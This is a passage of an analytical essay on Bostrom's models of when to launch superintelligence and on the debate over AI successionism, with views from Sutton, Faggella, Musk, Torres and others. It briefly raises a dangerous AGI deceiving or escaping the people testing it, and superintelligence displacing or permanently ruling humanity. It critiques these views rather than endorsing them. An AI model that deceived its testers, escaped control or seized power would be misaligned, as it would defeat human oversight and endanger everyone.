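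The model gives this result because the gains and losses from waiting another year balance when the risk is 19%. Another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. About four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is about 2%. The small difference between this loss and the reduction in risk is the value of the extra year that everyone else lives before facing the risk.

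The following table applies the formula to other delays, starting from a risk of 50%.

| Delay | Risk at launch | People who die while waiting | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 866 |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 21% | 899 |
| 20 years | 7% | 39% | 807 |
| 30 years | 2% | 53% | 666 |

By this measure, waiting thirty years for a fairly safe launch is worse than launching today with a 50% chance that everyone dies.

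In the model, the starting risk affects how long people should wait but not the level of risk at which they should launch. If the risk is already below 19%, they should launch immediately. For example, someone who thought that a launch today had a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that this chance would fall by a tenth each year, should not wait even a month.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at any risk below about 69%. If the risk halves every year, they should wait about four years from a starting risk of 50%, by which time it has fallen to about 3%. Long waits are best when progress falls between these two rates, or when the starting risk is very high.

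One of the model's simplifications makes waiting look deadlier than it is. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but 2.5% die each year in the model. This is because it turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now. Over a ten-year wait, 22% of people die in the model, compared with about 8% at today's death rate.

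Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in the timing formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to between 6% and 7%, and reaching that level takes about twenty years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged during that time, so the best delay is between nine and a half and twenty years. The break-even risk stays at 97% because it depends only on the average number of years left.

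Someone with an impersonal view could use the same reasoning, but they would weigh the benefit of waiting against the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. If that chance were 0.1% a year, they should wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, this would take about 39 years. They would accept a much longer delay than Bostrom's 9.4 years even if they agreed with him about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is becoming safer.

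### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

The simple model treats a year of life in the thirtieth century as worth as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this with a discount rate ρ, the percentage by which people value a year less for each year they have to wait for it. He models the risk of dying separately, so ρ measures pure impatience. The acceptable risk at launch becomes

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *k*)

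Discounting future years of life has its largest effect on the choice between now and never. At a moderate rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today, and 40 expected years about 18. The break-even risk therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the risk exceeded (*m*₀ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *k*), which is about 35% when ρ is 3% and *k* is 0.1. A better future gives people more reason to launch while they are alive to benefit, but also more reason to take care that the launch succeeds.

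Impatience also has the opposite effect if later life is better. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. When only the length of life matters, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. When later life is twice as good, the same change shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

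Finally, Bostrom allows that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His main version raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk would be 93%.

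The table shows the delays he finds best if launching today carries a 50% risk. Each column adds one assumption to those in the column before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Length of life only | 3% discounting | Later life twice as good | Diminishing value of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
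| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

These assumptions about value hardly affect the delays when safety research makes good progress, but when it makes little or none, they can switch the answer between "now" and "never". The rate of progress is therefore the most important number in the model, and nobody has measured it.

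The exponent of 0.74 is also questionable. Someone with those preferences would refuse Bostrom's coin toss, but would accept it if winning multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6. A person with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of living another 102 years. Some people might, but members of the AI risk community are probably not typical in this respect, and estimates based on ordinary lifespans are weak evidence of how people would value the ninth century of their lives.

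### Growth as well as survival

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). His planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to stop using the AI depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

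A calculation of the same kind shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, with present consumption equal to 1. The planner chooses the number of years *T* that maximises

e^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(e^(0.1*T*))

Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times that year's consumption, measured by the value people then place on extra consumption. Ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times its consumption.

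If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), the planner should use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If the value of extra consumption instead falls with the square of consumption, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4.4%. The technology and the danger are the same in both cases, but the planner accepts much less risk in the second because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods and lose everything if they die.

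Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. Suppose people are so rich that consuming more is worth nothing to them, but AI would halve their death rate. Their life expectancy would double, and Bostrom's formula gives a break-even risk of 50%. So the hope of defeating ageing can justify much larger gambles than the hope of wealth. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth but no great medical advance should be much more cautious than Bostrom's models suggest.

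### Who should be in a hurry

People's interests also differ in ways an average doesn't show. Bostrom observes that the old and the ill have the most to lose from waiting, while the young and healthy can accept more delay. By the timing formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year and there is no discounting, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of about 55%, so they would want a launch today at a 50% risk.

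A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch. If they care only about how long they live, they lose nothing by waiting until they begin to age, and should want the risk to keep falling until then.

Many policies give extra weight to people who are badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the old cannot wait for better odds, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. He notes that people in poor countries still have fewer years left to live on average, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

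The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old deserve extra weight and the launch should come sooner. Counting those who have lived the fewest years so far would instead favor the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which makes the two equal.

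Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living long past it adds little. This would make the best delay significantly longer, because a successful launch would bring less benefit and the young would risk losing a normal lifespan to gain years that hardly count. Leon Kass's defence of mortality supports a similar view. Bostrom replies that old age seems dispensable only because it now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful launch could remove.

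As evidence, Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study suggests that very old people value staying alive, and that relatives underestimate how much. But it weakens his claim that people in poor health should take larger risks for a better life, because most of these hospital patients would give up hardly any time to be well.

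### Fast to capability, then a short pause

The models so far assume that superintelligence could be launched today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up during the pause, because researchers could examine the actual system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. The easiest problems would be solved first, so progress would slow again.

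In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At 5% a year, the rate he assumes for the earlier period in some scenarios, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years.

This is why Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away by default, the risk starts at 50%, and it falls by 5% a year until then. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people can speed up development, the best plan in the model is to skip the five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch is then about 26% instead of 20%, but in the model the extra six percentage points are justified because everyone who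 would have died in those five years has a chance of being saved.

Bostrom's advice depends on rates he chose for illustration. The case for hurrying fails if researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker systems, or if a dangerous AGI could deceive or escape the people testing it. The case for a late pause is stronger, since it assumes only that a month of research is more useful with the real system than without it. People could accept that and still want to develop AGI slowly.

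A further model adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts out believing that seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Each time research removes another fifth of the risk, the system takes a new test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even these crude tests help. In the five-year scenario above, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios they shorten the wait, because the decision-maker can launch earlier if the system keeps passing. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

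He also doubts that anyone could carry out the ideal pause. Of the options he considers, he most favours the leading developer pausing for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when they catch up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than most of the optimal pauses in his models.

### Would the cure arrive?

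All of these results depend on superintelligence bringing rejuvenation, and in the models it does so immediately. Bostrom offers little direct support for this. He says superintelligence could greatly accelerate medicine and restore the old to youthful vigour, and he calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out uploading and any progress against accidents or infections.

He is more cautious about AI just short of AGI. He doubts that it would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face the same obstacles. The superintelligence might predict their effects well enough to make some trials unnecessary, or manufacture and distribute them faster than people could. But it would still take decades to observe directly whether a treatment kept people young for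 that long.

If people do not discount the future, a delay in treatment barely changes the break-even risk. Suppose the launch succeeds but death rates stay the same for another 20 years, for example because trials are slow. Life expectancy after the launch falls from 1,400 years to 865, but the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 95%. The best launch date hardly changes either, since the treatments arrive 20 years after the launch whenever it takes place. With moderate discounting of 3%, however, the same delay lowers the break-even risk from 44% to 21%.

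The cure may also never come. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged, people would live an average of 176 years after it. The break-even risk is then 77%, and the best delay in the earlier example rises from 9.5 to about 12 years. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't require confidence in rejuvenation, as long as people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. If AI could add only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay would be about 20 years.

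The same arithmetic applies if rejuvenation is certain but only a tenth of people can get it. The average is again 176 years, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for a benefit that goes to someone else. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep life extension for themselves. Bostrom's paper sets aside questions about who benefits, except where they depend on the timing of the launch. This is a serious omission in an argument that gives so much attention to the poor and the sick.

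Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. He also models death rates dropping to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, this drop lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to nearly 15 years at 1.5%.

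A commenter complained that Bostrom shows how much progress in longevity medicine would change his conclusions but doesn't estimate how likely it is, although he varies the rate of safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that such progress, or progress in cryonics, would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He said longevity research had been slow so far but that AI might speed it up before full superintelligence, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early. He gave no probability, which leaves a gap in the argument, because narrower AI that can do biology might provide much of the benefit with less of the danger.

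### Children, descendants and strangers

Jan Kulveit, an early commenter, objected that the models leave out most of what people want. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison failed here because a utilitarian planner decides about the operation without considering the patient's own wishes.

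Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and responded to each. He expects concern for children, which favours waiting, to be roughly cancelled out by concern for elderly parents, which favours speed. He replied that most people already don't understand the technology they use, and that AI could explain the world better. The wish that humanity should continue belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for later. On the surgery, he replied that patients make the final decision, but someone else can still work out the odds.

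The reply about parents is less convincing than the others. It treats care between generations as if one person's gain could offset another's loss, but a failed launch would kill the children and the parents together. A patient facing surgery, by contrast, is often comforted to know that the family will live on if the operation fails. The reply also leaves out people's hopes for grandchildren not yet born.

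Another commenter asked what a politician would say if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost anyone would call that a catastrophe, but on the view that only the welfare of people now alive matters, there is little wrong with it. Bostrom answered that he considers this view one part of a more complex ethics, not correct by itself, and that he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

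A third commenter measured how much this matters by recoding the simple timing model and assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people 1,120 expected years of life. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. If they gave up half their expected years, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

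These figures are the best evidence in the discussion that the case for haste is easily overturned. Waiting much longer than is best for people now alive leaves each of them only slightly worse off and makes humanity much safer. Someone with only a modest concern for descendants would therefore prefer the longer wait, even without believing in astronomical numbers of future lives.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would not answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. Someone could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers this unacceptable paternalism when everyone might die as a result.

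He offers no survey, so his prediction is only a plausible guess. One of Bostrom's defenders in the forum cited the survey by Schubert and his colleagues as evidence that few people care strongly about the distant future, but someone who cares little about it can still refuse to bet their family's lives on a cure for ageing.

### A deal that kills most people

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his formulas can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter used this to compare two cases. In the first, a superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. In the second, there is a 97% chance that it kills everyone and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years in both cases, so they are equally good in the simple model, and both are better than doing nothing. Almost everyone would find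 the first case monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should consider the second worse, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to rebuild.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how benefits are distributed and how people value extra years. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress. Egalitarians might object even to a lottery that gave everybody equal chances, because it would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives.

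The first reply is fair, and his later models do lower the acceptable risk, but under several of them launching is still the better choice at a risk of 20% or more. The distinction between killing and allowing progress also helps little, because a company that launches a system with a known 20% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. A patient may accept such odds, and a surgeon may then operate, but neither may impose the operation on the rest of the hospital. Häggström therefore asks for the consent of most of the world's people.

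The models also leave out fates other than death and a long, good life. One commenter feared that powerful people would control an obedient AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He thinks this could raise the tolerable chance of misalignment, perhaps as high as 100% under his assumptions. The first possibility strengthens the case for delay and the second weakens it, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

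### How people might use the paper

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration and retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible. He said the same was true of much of his other work, and that he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

Häggström, who is angrier about the paper, calls its restriction to people now alive a deniability clause that lets Bostrom say reckless conclusions are only the result of a calculation. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they publish first and what they postpone, especially if superintelligence might arrive before they finish the postponed part. He writes that the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. He is particularly worried about Dario Amodei, whom he considers intelligent enough to see its faults but highly motivated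 to overlook them.

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and in the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and admits that the companion analysis of existential risk might never get done. But the abstract states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and the conclusion repeats the comparison. The working paper on his website calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits the models better, because they show what follows if rejuvenation is likely and safety research goes well, without establishing either.

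## Whether replacement by AI counts as a disaster

In Bostrom's models of delay, a failed AI launch is bad because it kills people now alive. Some people who share his hopes for the far future are less sure that a failed launch would make that future bad. Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with AI would be acceptable or good if the successors were worthy. A successionist can agree with Yudkowsky that AI will probably displace us without calling it a catastrophe.

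### Advocates of succession

The idea slightly predates the Extropians' mailing list. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as the offspring of human culture. They would work for us at first and then, like natural children, seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also imagined a robot surgeon gradually moving a patient's mind into a computer, so some people might join their successors.

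Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), thinks that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
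3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

All four claims are predictions, and Patel accepted them without agreeing that people should welcome the result. The fourth is less certain than Sutton suggests, because intelligence and power are only loosely related among humans. For example, the physicists who designed nuclear weapons do not control them, although a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more.

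Sutton welcomes succession because he takes "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. Unlike parents, who can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, he expects designers to understand what they make and be able to improve it. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have no say over nuclear weapons anyway, that humanity's record is poor, and that we should not feel entitled to the future just because we were here first.

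Later in the conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first reason, because if nobody can decide how the world is run, nobody can guarantee a place in it to people who refuse the change.

Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, is more selective. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", an artificial mind whose abilities and moral value so far exceed humanity's that we should want it to take over. Faggella wants this mind to be conscious and to keep extending life into new forms. The subtitle of *Martin Rees*, his podcast interview with the British astronomer, includes the condition of consciousness: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Much of the AI that a company might build would fail Faggella's test, and he and the journalist Robert Wright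 discussed, among other topics, which kinds of succession to avoid in an interview for NonZero Newsletter (2026).

In Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella also sorts opinions by how far intelligence should go beyond humans (preservation, progression or ascension) and by how to get there (control, collaboration or openness). Someone could want ascension and still want strict controls on the way there.

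Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have a looser standard. The 2022 founding notes of e/acc, their best-known online movement, professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. The notes argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours life that captures and uses more energy, so civilisation should expand, and that intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach the stars. But a physical tendency towards an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is good, since a forest fire also uses energy quickly. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) discusses a Business Insider article whose headline said that e/acc's followers don't care if AI replaces humans. The founding notes also allow a milder reading, in which machines take intelligence into space while people continue to live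 on Earth.

### Musk, Page and the bootloader

Elon Musk used to describe replacement by AI as something to fear. In 2014, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as if humans were just that. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

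*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces Musk's post and some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk meant a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treated the post as a new version of his old warning and noted that he was still concerned about safety.

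The post does not say that people should disappear, though the gloomy reading is natural because a bootloader's work is finished once the main system runs. In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December, Musk said people should not disappear. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He wants humans to remain as a last safeguard because nobody knows how robust digital minds will be. He prefers the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish.

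Earlier in the year, Zvi (2026) concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. The Tablet interview is better evidence of his view than a one-line post, though he gave it after two months of criticism.

Musk has long told a story in which he defends humanity. As Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once called him a "speciesist". Peter Singer had popularized "speciesism" as a term for prejudice against animals, and Page supposedly applied it to Musk's preference for humans over digital life.

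Accounts of this quarrel differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). The New York Times placed it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015 and, according to Business Insider (2023), reported that Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually. Musk gave a much harsher account in court, testifying that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived (quoted in Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

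The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he had heard Larry Page and Elon Musk argue, and that Page had called Musk a "specieist". In Tegmark's account, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. This is fairly good evidence that Page used the word. The claim that he would accept the killing of everyone depends on Musk's testimony to a jury, given while Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft.

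### The argument in steps

Successionists seldom set out their reasoning in full, but most of what they write fits this argument:

1. A life has value because of the kind of mind it involves, one that can feel, understand, love and create. Belonging to a particular species adds nothing.
2. AI could have minds of this kind in greater measure, because there could be more of them, living longer and experiencing more.
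3. A future that contains more of what is valuable is better than one that contains less.
4. So a future in which such AIs replaced humanity could be better than one in which humanity continued.

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives, in which software minds count as equal to ours, already accepts much of this argument. But the first three steps support adding AI minds to the world, which doesn't justify removing people from it. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to humans and still use almost all of that light. If human lives have any value of their own, a future with both kinds of mind is better than one with machines alone.

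Replacing humans with AI is a gain only if the two cannot coexist. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable might support that premise, but he would need to show that humans can't survive alongside more powerful minds, and his four reasons don't establish that.

The third step also requires the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, people replaced by an AI would have grounds for complaint, but an AI that nobody ever builds would not, because it has lost nothing.

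### Whether anybody would be there

Successors without consciousness would be a disaster by Faggella's standard, and the second step of the argument would fail. Nobody knows how to test for consciousness in a machine. In some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, which suitable software could reproduce. In others, it depends on physical structure, and ordinary computers would not be conscious however cleverly they behaved. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

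A successionist might reply that even a small chance that the successors would be conscious is enough to justify replacement. Suppose the chance is 1% and the future of conscious successors would be worth a million times humanity's. Replacement would then have ten thousand times the expected value of humanity continuing, although by far the most likely result would be a universe without conscious beings.

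The same reasoning gives a strong argument for waiting, because a thousand years of research would use up very little of Bostrom's billion-year future. Raising the chance of conscious successors from 1% to 2% would double that future's expected value, provided nothing else destroyed civilisation in the meantime. Successionists who reason this way should be among the people in the AI debate most willing to wait. A reader of *The memetics of AI successionism*, a LessWrong post on why such ideas spread, made a similar point, writing "Let future people choose AI, not us".

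Yudkowsky thinks that an AI successor's being conscious would not be enough to make replacement acceptable. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argued that a future shaped by minds that had not inherited human values in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". His best example is boredom, since a mind with nearly all our values but no wish for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. He does not require successors to be biological, and his Fun Theory allows for minds very different from ours, so long as they have lives that we would recognise as worth living. He disagrees with successionists mainly about how likely a worthy successor is to appear without careful design.

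Robin Hanson has replied to such arguments that values change anyway. Our ancestors would have disliked much of what we believe, and our biological descendants may end up as strange to us as any machine. This weakens the case for fixing today's values permanently, but it doesn't show that all changes in values are equally acceptable, because the people who changed their minds about slavery or religion could still be bored, grieve and love their children. Current AI systems learn from human writing, so they start with more of our values than Yudkowsky assumed in 2009, but that doesn't settle whether they would keep those values once they no longer needed us.

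### Killing and choosing

AI could kill eight billion people in a week and replace them with a civilisation of happy machines. The same civilisation could also arise after people gradually stopped having children, with the last of them dying in comfort three centuries from now. The successionist argument implies that these outcomes are almost equally good, because the years of life lost in the killing are negligible compared with the trillions of lives that follow.

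Almost everyone else sees the first as mass murder and the second as sad or merely strange. The argument leaves out living people's claim not to be killed, which doesn't depend on how admirable their killers are. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of an alien fleet on its way to exterminate us. If scientists discovered that the aliens had richer minds than ours, we would not be obliged to stop defending ourselves.

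For AI to replace humanity peacefully, every community on Earth would have to stop having children and keep to that decision for generations. A few thousand dissenters would be enough to continue the species, so if people can refuse, humans and their successors will probably live side by side. An advocate who expects humanity to vanish by choice is therefore assuming either a degree of agreement that nobody could expect from a free population or a good deal of pressure.

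### Preferring one's own kind

Musk says he answered by asking Page which team he was on. The philosopher Bernard Williams had asked nearly the same question in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. If a human agrees with them and offers to help, Williams thought, the appropriate question is "Which side are you on?" In his view, humans don't need a justification from outside human life to care about one another, because all our values start from a human life.

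Singer objects that racists have also defended themselves by appealing to loyalty to their own kind. He argues that if a being can suffer, its suffering matters as much as a similar amount of ours. This is a powerful objection to cruelty towards animals, and it would apply to cruelty towards conscious AI. It has less force against people who decline to build their successors, because they are not harming anybody, just as a parent who feeds her own child first does no wrong to a child who was never conceived. Partiality towards humans would be harder to defend if conscious AIs already existed and humans proposed to destroy them to stay in charge.

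Some humanists object to replacement even if it is peaceful and the new minds are better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, not just to maintain the total amount of value, just as people don't trade in an old friend for a slightly better one. Cohen was not writing about AI, but his argument directly challenges the third step. It also gives a reason to protect humanity even if better minds are possible.

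Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a "new humanism" in the same spirit, and quotes former congressman Brad Carson, who wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Unlike Yudkowsky, a humanist of this sort would object to replacement even if engineers had solved every technical problem and the machines shared all our values.

### Torres and gradual replacement

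Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics, thinks the debate over successionism draws attention away from a broader and more common view. Torres (2026) calls this view "pro-extinctionism" in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Successionists want new machines to displace us, while transhumanists want to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. According to Torres, *Homo sapiens* would die out either way, and many people who object to the first plan are committed to the second.

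Many transhumanists would answer that they only want posthumans to exist alongside humans, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers this view totally implausible, arguing that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans for long, because humans would take up space and resources but be useless to beings who surpassed them in everything.

People who worry about AI can't easily dismiss this, because they say the same about a superintelligence that is indifferent to us. Yudkowsky has argued that such a machine would not leave us the Earth's share of sunlight just because that share is tiny. He compared the machine to a man worth $170 billion, who doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, although $77 is the same fraction of his wealth.

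But the comparison also shows where Torres's argument could fail, because coexistence depends on whether the more powerful beings care about the weaker ones. People support elderly parents who will never work again, and posthumans who had once been human, or had human relatives, might have similar attachments. The history of strong societies meeting weak ones is a reason to doubt this. Torres has not shown that coexistence is impossible, but it looks uncertain, and that is a serious objection to gambling on it.

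The transhumanist's other answer is that voluntary change is not extinction. Suppose a woman takes a treatment that slows her ageing, later improves her memory, and after two centuries of such steps is no longer human in the ordinary sense. At no point has anyone died. If everybody eventually made the same choices, the biological species would end without a single victim. The term "pro-extinctionism" covers this case and the killing of eight billion people alike, which obscures the difference that matters most to the people concerned. (Uploading is more doubtful, because the upload may be only a copy.)

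Torres has a stronger argument about whether the choices would be free. Someone who had to accept a brain implant to find work, or to give her children any influence over how they lived, would be consenting little more than formally. Under the transhumanists' own principle of morphological freedom, the change is voluntary only if people who refuse it can still live well and raise children who can do the same.

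The evidence that leading figures favour extinction is mostly inference. Torres cites Sam Altman's statements that people must merge with machines and Amodei's remark that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but argues that it would die out anyway. Someone can be blamed for ignoring a foreseeable consequence without wanting it. According to Torres, Yudkowsky once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways". Torres reads this as a possible ethical reason to get rid of us, but the remark could just as well come from someone who wants to make people happier.

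### What laboratory staff are said to believe

In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company. The employee expected superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. This was not the outcome he wanted, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and he thought it "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco regard such a "handover" as one of the better outcomes.

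Handover differs from succession because humans survive and may live comfortably. Teslo objects that nobody has explained what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it. She contrasts this with Alexander's view that people should let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once they are satisfied that it is fully aligned, and she doubts that anyone could ever be sure it was.

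Teslo says that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position", although she has overheard people say that humanity could disappear if something better took its place. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote this. Her essay is good evidence that somebody who builds these systems talks this way, and that he was resigned rather than enthusiastic. It can't show how many of his colleagues agree, because newcomers remember and write about the people with startling opinions.

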